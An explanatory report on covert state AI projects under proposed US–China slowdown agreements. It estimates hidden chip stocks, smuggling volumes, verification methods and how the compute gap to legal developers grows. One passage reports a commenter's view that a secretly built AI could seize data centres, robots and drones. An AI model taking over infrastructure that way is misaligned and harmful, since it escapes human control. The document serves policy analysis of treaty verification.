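# The compute gap between covert and legal AI projects, and what it does to training efficiency

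## What is a covert AI project, and which gap is being measured?

A covert AI project is an AI development programme that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement limiting AI. The idea comes from proposals for such agreements, which several research groups have drafted but no rival governments have yet signed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the scale of AI training and curbing dangerous lines of research. The two governments do not trust each other, so a key part of the proposal is a way for each to verify how the other uses its computing hardware.

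No inspection regime finds everything, so its designers have to ask how long an undetected project would need to overtake the declared developers. If it could do so within a year of the agreement, the side that kept its word would have slowed down for nothing. If it needed fifteen or twenty years, two rivals who each expected the other to cheat might still both be better off inside the agreement. Scott Alexander, who helped write one plan for such an agreement, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the signatories must get what they want out of a slowdown before a cheat has time to catch up.

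That plan is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* describes Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher. *Plan A* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones, of which *Plan A* estimates they would find about 98.5 per cent. They move all these chips into data centres that the other side can audit. Companies keep developing AI under a shared ceiling on capabilities, publishing their research methods and keeping only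 the trained models secret. Kokotajlo thinks a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, when the deal stops the race roughly a year short of it and the project can read nearly all the published research. A member of the team replied that computing power (compute) is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have far less of it. The scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), against some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of which go to AI research and development. The full modelling is in the scenario's covert project supplement, but the team's figures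 quoted here come from shorter versions in its posts and in replies like this one.

In the same thread, some people doubted that either government would cheat. One commenter argued that leaders frightened enough of AI to sign a drastic agreement would be too frightened to break it in secret. Another answered that they would still be tempted, because each government could gain power over its rival by building an AI more capable than the two would jointly choose. Plan A does not depend on which commenter is right, because the deal is meant to hold up even if the other side is cheating as hard as it can.

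### Chips, training runs and experiments

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple additions and multiplications at once. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, defines each such operation as one FLOP and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing speed. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The hidden project in the scenario is a little smaller than the amount of compute that Epoch estimates smugglers have already brought into China.

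A developer uses its chips for several things at once. The best known is the training run, a long computation that adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. These runs need machines that are hard to overlook. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems of more than 100,000 chips that cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. It also finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

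Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, such as a different mix of training data or a new way to arrange the network, and they discard most of them. These experiments take a great deal of hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company in 2027 would use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and another 20 per cent for generating synthetic training data. Final training runs and outside customers would each take less than experiments. A project that is short of chips therefore has less compute for training and can test fewer of the ideas that would reduce the compute it needs.

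### Effective compute

Better methods can stand in for hardware. If a new training technique reaches the same capability with half the computation, then a project that adopts it is in the same position as one that doubled its chips and kept the old technique. Researchers fold the two into one quantity, effective compute, which the slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define as compute times the quality of AI algorithms. In symbols,

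E = C × A

where C is the compute that goes into training and A is training efficiency, the factor by which a project's algorithms, data and methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. A only has meaning relative to some date. Open Philanthropy's report on the compute-centric framework, for example, asks how much compute would have sufficed to train human-level AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. A project with A = 10 on that scale gets from each FLOP what a developer in 2020 would have needed ten to get.

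A commenter on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future* guesses, plausibly, that physical training compute rose about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while effective compute rose roughly a thousandfold. If that is right, better methods supplied the remaining factor of ten, which a count of chips alone would miss.

Dividing the legal project's effective compute by the covert project's gives the total gap between them:

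E(legal) / E(covert) = [C(legal) / C(covert)] × [A(legal) / A(covert)]

The first ratio on the right is close to the hardware gap, which is the legal project's hardware divided by the covert project's. The second is the efficiency gap. A legal project with 100 times the hardware and three times the training efficiency has 300 times the effective compute. If the covert project then steals or copies every method the legal one has, the efficiency gap falls to 1 and the total gap falls to 100. Copying methods can't reduce the total gap further because it doesn't give the covert project more hardware.

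The efficiency gap can even drop below 1. A reader of the team's post *Additional Research for Plan A* asked what would stop a secret project from recreating algorithms that the agreement forbids everyone else to use. A legal developer that obeys such a ban could end up with worse methods than the covert project, and only its hardware would keep it ahead. Plan A relies on hardware for much this reason. In the same thread, one of the authors wrote that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't", and that the scenario deliberately expands legal compute while holding algorithmic progress back. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapses, the extra compute would allow a much faster race.

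The multiplication rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the hardware gap equals the gap in training compute, which is true only if both projects use the same share of their chips for training, for the same length of time. A covert project has no customers to serve, so it may use a larger share. If it put half its hardware into training while the legal project put in a fifth, a hundredfold hardware gap would shrink to a fortyfold gap in training compute. The second assumption is that each method helps a small project as much as a large one, but some methods help only at large scale.

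### Compared with whose hardware?

"Far less compute" can mean very different numbers, depending on which legal hardware is counted. The table below compares the scenario's covert project, which has 500,000 H100e, with different counts of legal hardware. The last row uses an invented share, only to show how the share affects the result.

| Legal hardware in the comparison | Size in H100e | Hardware gap |
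|---|---|---|
| The world's whole stock, start of 2029 | about 200 million | about 400 |
| All compute for AI research and development | about 100 million | about 200 |
| The largest single developer, if it held a fifth of research compute | 20 million | 40 |

Comparing a covert project's compute with the world's stock is useful to an inspector, who wants to know what fraction of all chips escaped oversight. It is a poor measure of a race between covert and legal projects, because much of the world's stock is used to answer customers' questions rather than to improve models, while a covert project could put nearly all its compute into research.

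Total research compute is a better guide to how fast legal developers as a group find new methods, especially under Plan A, which requires them to publish what they learn and so in effect pool their experiments. But they do not pool their training runs. Each model is trained on one project's hardware, and the most capable legal model probably comes from the developer with the most hardware. The right comparison for who has the stronger AI is therefore between the covert project and the largest single legal developer, and "hardware gap" refers to this comparison. It gives the smallest of the three numbers, so using the 400 from the first row as the covert project's disadvantage against its strongest rival could overstate that disadvantage by a factor of ten.

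The size of the gap also depends on the date at which it is measured. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team put the covert project at about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. Legal developers in the scenario keep adding chips for years after the deal, so the covert project would fall steadily further behind them even if it never lost a chip. The covert project's compute is uncertain too. The team's median estimate of what a state could hide, before any of it is detected, is 1.5 million H100e, and using that figure would divide every gap in the table by three.

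### How far behind, and how dangerous

All these ratios measure the relative gap, which is how far the covert project trails the leader. They do not show whether the covert project can build something dangerous, because that depends on its absolute effective compute and on how much a dangerous system requires.

The team has made claims of both kinds. Its claim that a covert project could not keep pace with the transparent ones is about the relative gap. In the comment with the 30-fold figure, the team member also estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project would reach "TED-AI" (top-expert-dominating AI) undetected before 2040. That estimate is about an absolute level, which a covert project could reach even if the legal developers were still far ahead.

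A covert project with half a million H100s, a four-hundredth of the world's hardware, would still be enormous by the standards of 2023. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running at 30 per cent of that speed in a single cluster, half a million of them would complete GPT-4's entire training computation in about a day and a half, though a hidden project might have to scatter its chips over many sites, which would slow it down. One reader of the team's research post noted that if a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, 1.5 million H100e could run at least 1.5 million brains. That assumption is contestable, and nobody knows how to write the program. But the worry is about how much compute the covert project has in absolute terms, so it would remain even if legal developers bought more chips.

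Which of the two measures matters more depends on the kind of agreement. Plan A also discusses a "Plan S", under which the world shuts down frontier AI development altogether. A team member replying under the announcement thought that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone else also has strong AI, but might gain a real one under Plan S, where nobody does. The other commenter in the exchange disagreed and thought Plan A was more vulnerable, because a secretly built AI could seize many existing data centres, robots and drones, whereas in a world without them it would have to build its own factories in plain sight.

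The absolute level also changes over time. Astral Codex Ten lists improving chips and algorithms as a separate danger from hidden chips. A system that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may later take only academic-grade hardware. Then anyone with a few scattered supercomputers could build it, and rivals who do not trust each other could no longer make a deal that holds, no matter how many more chips the legal developers had.

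## How much compute could a secret project obtain and keep?

A government that planned to cheat would acquire most of its secret chips before signing an agreement. Until the agreement takes effect, foreign inspectors have no right to count its chips, and manufacturers still sell them in bulk. Afterwards, under a deal like Plan A, the two governments control the supply. The hidden stock is therefore likely to be about as large on the first day as it will ever be. It then shrinks as inspectors find some chips and others fail and are not replaced.

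### Chips diverted before the deal

A state can most easily hide chips it already has. By Epoch AI's estimates, about two thirds of China's compute at the end of 2025 was legally imported or made in China, and the government could leave some of it out of its declaration. Legal imports add to the chips it could hide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the new American licences for Nvidia's H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory, are difficult to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

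Sellers' records limit how many chips a government can hide. Astral Codex Ten points out that most chips sit in data centres that use a whole power plant's electricity, and that investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If those records show that a country received a million chips and it declares 900,000, it has to account for the other 100,000. The size of a covert project therefore depends on how large a shortfall its government can explain away.

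The AI Futures Project estimates, with an 80 per cent interval, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China runs a competent diversion effort, starting one year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in the group's *Plan A*. It comes from the covert project supplement, which a reader quoted in the comments on a list of research ideas for *Plan A*.

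Several other figures for hidden compute look inconsistent because they are on different scales. The table converts them to a common scale, using the scenario's world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80 per cent interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| The team's median, before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
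| Top of the 80 per cent interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder if inspectors locate 98.5 per cent | 1.5% | 3 million |

The median and the branch figure both fall inside the interval. Since the median doesn't account for detection, the branch's 500,000 chips could be what remains after a project has lost two thirds of its stock, or the total for a project that collected fewer to begin with. Either way, it is a fairly moderate case of cheating. A test of whether the plan would work in a bad case should use a number nearer 3 million, six times as many.

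Scott Alexander's figure of 98.5 per cent is also consistent with the team's estimate, if he means it as a cautious bound. He writes that the United States could be confident of "at least" 98.5 per cent, and the remaining 1.5 per cent is just above the top of the team's interval. But he applies the figure both to the world's existing chips and to China's. Epoch's numbers imply that China held only roughly 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, 1.5 per cent of China's chips in 2029 would be about 270,000 H100e.

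The estimate depends most on its assumption of competent American enforcement. If the United States started late, or didn't fund the people who trace chips, the range would no longer apply. A longer run-up would also give China more time to collect chips. The estimate counts a diversion as successful even if the evidence against it is only ambiguous, so American intelligence already suspects some of the hidden projects inside the range. The AI Futures Project says that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, that it remains substantially uncertain, and that more work could improve the analysis considerably.

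### What smuggling shows

The best available test of these numbers is the smuggling of chips that the United States has tried to keep out of China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (H100e), inferred from partial evidence because nobody observed most of those chips.

Epoch made two estimates, the first by tracking chips as they leave legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing, and two cases make up nearly nine tenths of this. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e by Epoch's count. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could list equipment equal to only about 86,000 of these at Megaspeed's sites.

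Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected schemes. Its median guess is that a quarter of the diverted compute has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a rough check, if half of the alleged chips arrived and they were a quarter of the real trade, the total would be about 560,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 on this side.

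The second estimate starts from the market inside China. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers. For 2024, Epoch multiplied a range of 38 to 150 sellers by a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. It made a similar calculation for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch averaged the two simulations, with more weight on the first, to reach 660,000.

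The rough agreement between the two methods is only somewhat reassuring, because several of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging them produced a narrower interval than either method gave alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Older estimates are not independent checks either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that work to reach 452,000 H100e, and Epoch borrowed from it for its own model of the market.

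C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, looked for individual transactions instead. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. If the shipped chips had about the same unit price as the universities' chips, the two findings together cover roughly 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It also investigated Megaspeed, whose imports totaled $4.6 billion, and reports that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

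The difference in scale between the two studies is useful for designing inspections. Public records showed small parcels, but two very large importers or buyers accounted for most of the known volume. A covert project that needed half a million H100e quickly would probably have to make deals on that larger scale, and those deals are the ones that have attracted prosecutors and reporters.

Confident estimates of the most chips a smuggling network could supply have not held up well. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* cites people familiar with American investigations who doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000 restricted processors to one country. The Supermicro case alone allegedly involves about 80,000. The indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth of servers reached China, but other passages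 suggest the Justice Department believes at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case did.

### Why hiding from a treaty partner is different

Epoch's median comes to about 3 per cent of the world's compute at the time, twice the top of the AI Futures interval. Smugglers working for profit apparently obtained a larger share than the team expects a determined state to obtain. For the team's estimate to be right, a treaty would have to make hiding chips much harder than export controls have made smuggling them.

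There are decent reasons to think that hiding chips from a treaty partner would be harder than smuggling them past export controls. Smugglers have to hide chips only until they sell them, whereas a covert project has to hide them for a decade. Selling export-controlled chips is also legal inside China, so sellers could advertise. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, and the government would have to collect them without the previous owners talking. American enforcement has also been working from outside China. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes officials secretly placing location trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation. A treaty partner could inspect sites in China and ask to see financial records.

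Late discovery would also hurt a covert project much more than it hurts a smuggler, because the project still needs the machines after the smuggler has been paid. Epoch notes that catching a repeat smuggler reveals his earlier deliveries.

But a state, unlike a merchant, can give orders to the companies that own legal chips and doesn't need to make a profit. It would also start with chips whose paperwork is already false. Several hundred thousand H100e seem to be in China, although the sellers' records place them with a front company elsewhere. If inspectors asked for those chips, the Chinese government could say, perhaps truthfully, that it didn't know where they all were. Such a shortfall would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything, and the AI Futures estimate requires only that degree of ambiguity.

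The smuggling record therefore suggests that a secret project could obtain the estimated hidden stock of 500,000 to 1.5 million H100e, especially as world production grows. It provides very little evidence about whether anyone could keep such a stock secret for ten years, because nobody in the trade has had to.

### Making chips in secret

A country with its own chip industry could also try to produce hardware secretly. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures advanced chips in China. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei relied largely on a stockpile of TSMC-made dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to take over as that stockpile ran out. It calculated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month with at most 20,000 wafers, less than half of its advanced capacity.

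So a covert project could obtain chips in these quantities. As an illustration, if one die had a third of an H100's performance, half a million H100e would take 1.5 million dies. If SMIC made two million dies a month and the covert project diverted 5 per cent of them, it would have enough in 15 months.

Diverting new chips to a secret project would be difficult. Astral Codex Ten describes control of new chips as the easy part of Plan A because so few factories can make them, and auditors would be inside each one. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, so the project would have to divert products from a second supply chain unnoticed. A factory built in secret would need lithography machines, which only a handful of companies produce and whose customers are known. Hidden production is therefore mostly a danger before the deal, when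 a country could understate how many chips it has already made.

### What half a million chips could do

The scenario's 500,000 H100e would be enough for a very large training run. A real training run uses only part of its chips' speed, because they spend time waiting for data. Assume that the project gets 40 per cent of an H100's 10^15 operations a second and runs everything for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

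500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP

Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to use more than 10^26 FLOP. In 2025, Epoch estimated that the next version, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. The covert project could do more than three times as much computation as Grok 4 used in a little over three months. Even 200,000 H100e, the bottom of the AI Futures interval, could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, and the median of 1.5 million could perform about 5 × 10^27.

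These totals assume that the project stops all its experiments and uses every chip to train one model. Using only half the chips, or running them at only 20 per cent of full speed, would halve the totals. A run of this size would also be less unusual by the time Plan A begins. Extrapolating trends from before any agreement, Epoch projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030.

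The run would need a lot of electricity. Tom's Hardware lists the power of an H100-class chip at 700 watts, so half a million of them would draw 350 megawatts. If processors, networking and cooling add 50 to 100 per cent, the total is roughly 500 to 700 megawatts, about what a mid-sized power station supplies. Newer chips would reduce the total. Epoch's figures imply that one Nvidia B200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so 200,000 would be enough. At about a kilowatt each, they would draw 200 megawatts before cooling. That would still require a large industrial site with a grid connection or its own power plant.

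### Many small sites

A covert project might therefore spread its chips over many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied this possibility for the treaty it proposed in 2025, which is stricter than Plan A and would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft treaty already prohibited training across linked smaller clusters, and MIRI had assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow to make this practical. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews the published experiments on distributed training and presents a simulator that extrapolates their results to larger networks than anyone has tried.

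The results worried MIRI enough that its new draft treaty also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the project to use five times as many sites. These numbers are provisional, because they come from a simulator working beyond the range of its data and MIRI published them in a summary ahead of the full report.

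The number of sites is easier to check. Dividing 500,000 H100e into clusters of 16 gives 31,250 sites, in line with MIRI's "tens of thousands". Each needs a building, power, a network connection and visits from technicians. The chips would also run at less than the 40 per cent efficiency in the example above, because they would spend more time waiting for one another. MIRI thinks that chip tracing at the start of the treaty, inspections and whistleblowers would together make it highly unlikely that such a network stayed secret. MIRI advocates the treaty, which may colour its judgement, but staffing would be a real problem. Although each small site would draw less attention through its power use than a single large one, thousands of them would need far more people who know, or can guess, what they are for.

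### How inspectors might find it

The most detailed public account of how inspectors could check an AI agreement is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government. It describes six separate layers of verification, based on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which would include any covert project of the size discussed here.

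| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a record of its own activity | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up | Needs trusted computers to do the analysis |
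| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted communications and hacking | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system, because the layers are largely independent and each could in principle verify compliance alone. They add that a determined cheat could probably get around the three technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

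Network taps and power meters can reveal violations at declared data centres, but nobody can attach them to a data centre they haven't found. Chips with built-in controls would help more, since they could be designed not to work outside approved sites, but a covert project would be running older chips set aside before the deal. Finding these chips depends mostly on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies, and inspectors with supply records. These methods need little new technology, which is a considerable advantage if a deal comes soon, but the paper also describes their effectiveness as unclear.

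Satellite images can help, though Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement because they are less robust. An analyst might notice construction, cooling equipment or a new power line, but a building full of ordinary servers can have all of these too. An image is most useful when it gives inspectors a reason to visit, or when it matches something an informant has told them.

How long a project can stay secret depends heavily on how many people are involved. Suppose each person who knows about it has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the project has about an 82 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years. That chance falls to about 14 per cent with 2,000 people and to almost zero with 20,000. The rate is invented, and the chances would not really be independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch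 them closely. But under almost any assumptions of this sort, a project with ten times as many people is much harder to keep secret for a decade. This is a reason to doubt that a project at the top of the AI Futures interval, with nearly 3 million H100e, would survive as long as one at the bottom.

A member of the Plan A team has written that inspectors would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100e even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors, but that the team is less sure of this. Inspectors may also find some evidence without being able to prove that a project exists. Intelligence agencies have missed real weapons programmes and reported ones that did not exist, and a government accused based on one defector and a few photographs will deny everything. Its partner would then have to decide whether to abandon an agreement that might be working, while any covert project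 continued.

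## How large is the hardware gap to the largest legal developer?

In the *Plan A* scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If the largest legal developer held a quarter of the world's stock, the hardware gap would be

(0.25 × 200 million) / 500,000 = 100

The reference example below uses a gap of 100 to 1, which is easy to calculate with. This gap depends on the assumed one-quarter share, which can be checked against data on who has the chips today.

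The figure of 200 million H100e looks reasonable. The world had roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, so reaching 200 million three years later takes growth of about 2.15-fold a year. World capacity grew faster, 2.6-fold, in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Who has the compute

Measured by ownership, Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI data reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

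But Google rents out many of its chips and uses others for its own services, so its laboratory, Google DeepMind, can draw on only part of the fleet, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent most of what they use. The amount of compute each developer uses is therefore a better test of the one-quarter figure. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each median by Epoch's world total of 20 million H100e, as cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

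| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90 per cent interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3% |

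The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest developer. By the median estimates, the largest used about 9 per cent of the world's compute, well short of a quarter. If that share still held in 2029, the largest developer would have 18 million H100e and the hardware gap would be 36 to 1, close to the roughly 30 to 1 that a member of the Plan A team gave for the gap before the deal. The world total is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a lower Epoch count in January, which would raise OpenAI's share to 12 per cent and the gap to 46 to 1.

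The largest developer's share of world compute could grow by 2029. According to Epoch, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, both faster than world capacity. If Anthropic's compute grew in line with its spending, and its spending and world capacity kept growing at their current rates through 2028, its share would rise from 6 to about 22 per cent. But Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and at the same growth rate that would reach around $900 billion a year by the end of 2028. So 22 per cent is probably near the top of the plausible range for a company that rents its chips. Google could reach a quarter more easily, by giving DeepMind all of its chips.

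A gap of 100 to 1 therefore assumes a more concentrated industry than today's. The next table shows how the gap changes with the share of world compute that the covert project hides, for developers with 25 per cent and 9 per cent of the world's compute.

| Share of world compute hidden | Covert project, start of 2029 | Gap if the largest developer has 25% | Gap if it has 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (bottom of the team's 80 per cent interval) | 200,000 H100e | 250 | 90 |
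| 0.25% (the scenario) | 500,000 H100e | 100 | 36 |
| 0.75% (the team's median, before detection) | 1.5 million H100e | 33 | 12 |
| 1.4% (top of the interval) | 2.8 million H100e | 18 | 6 |

The gap ranges from 6-fold to 250-fold, mostly because it is uncertain how much hardware a state could hide. The hidden share varies 14-fold in the table, while the developer's share varies less than threefold.

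These gaps would also be smaller if the deal came before legal stocks had grown. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, slightly more than SpaceXAI was using. If the Chinese government had somehow collected all of this hardware, OpenAI would have had only 2.6 times as much.

### Hardware for research

The gap in research hardware is smaller, because a legal developer also uses hardware to serve customers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development, including training, and the other half for inference (running finished models for users). If the largest developer in the reference example did the same, it would have 25 million H100e for research. The gap would be 50 to 1 for a covert project that used all its hardware for research.

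Regulation could narrow this research gap further. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, list steps towards Plan A that governments could take earlier, including a rule that developers use 80 per cent of their compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and development. Under that rule, the 100 to 1 gap in hardware would be a 20 to 1 gap in research hardware. The chips serving customers would still be useful to a government in an emergency, since developers could quickly move them to research if the rule lapsed.

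### A large Chinese site in late 2026

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much Chinese-made hardware one site can hold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e, built from Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Ben Cottier's Epoch report of November 2026 puts its capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100e. The scenario's covert project would have about six times as much compute as Horinger and less than half as much as Colossus 2.

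The Ascend chips need far more electricity for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while Colossus 2 uses about 0.8 if its power is the 946 megawatts given in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Half a million H100e of Horinger's hardware would therefore draw around 1,050 megawatts, about as much as the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which is first on Epoch's list at 1,037 megawatts, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Building that much capacity would cost about $40 billion at Horinger's capital cost per H100e. A Chinese government choosing which chips to hide would have good reason to hide imported Nvidia chips and declare the Ascends.

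Epoch AI expects Horinger to expand to 141,000 H100e in early 2028. It also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, Horinger would have about 2 per cent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

### Growth and wear

The same thing would happen to a covert project after a deal, because legal developers could go on buying chips while the hidden ones wore out. Let G(0) be the hardware gap at the start, g the factor by which the largest developer's hardware grows each year, and s the share of hidden chips that survive each year. If the covert project can't obtain replacements, the gap after t years is

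G(t) = G(0) × (g / s)^t

Suppose that each year legal hardware doubles and 90 per cent of the hidden chips survive. The gap then grows by a factor of 2 / 0.9, or about 2.2, every year. A 100-fold gap becomes 222-fold after one year and about 5,400-fold after five.

Plan A allows much faster growth than that. In a passage from its supplements that Forethought quotes, the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (1.3-fold to twofold) a year from 2034 to 2040. The table starts from the reference gap at the beginning of 2030 and assumes that the largest developer keeps its share of the world's stock and that a tenth of the hidden chips fail each year. For Plan A, it uses growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for the first four years and 0.2 for the fifth.

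| Years after the start | Hidden H100e still working | Gap, no legal growth | Gap, 2.6-fold growth a year | Gap, Plan A's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 450,000 | 111 | 290 | 560 |
| 2 | 405,000 | 123 | 830 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 365,000 | 137 | 2,400 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 328,000 | 152 | 7,000 | 96,000 |
| 5 | 295,000 | 169 | 20,000 | 170,000 |

The gap grows so fast that the disagreement over its starting size soon matters less. A gap of 36 would reach 100 in about seven months at Plan A's rate, and in just under a year at 2.6-fold growth.

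The last column warrants some scepticism because it implies that one developer has 50 billion H100e in 2035. That is only possible in an economy like the one Astral Codex Ten describes, where AI makes GDP grow by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages each year. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that construction could be that fast, given the limits on grid connections, memory and chip factories. A team member replied that these limits slow growth, but not enough to rule out the scenario's rates. Even if the team is wrong, five years of growth at the recent pace would still produce a gap of about 20,000.

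The assumption about wear is much less secure. A commenter on the same announcement wrote that most GPUs (the family of processors that includes the H100) probably break after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that couldn't buy more. This was an impression, without data, and it fits a wide range of failure rates. If half the chips failed within five years, about 87 per cent would survive each year, and a covert project that started with 500,000 H100e would have 125,000 left after ten years. If nine in ten failed within five years, only 63 per cent would survive each year, and the project would have 5,000 left after ten.

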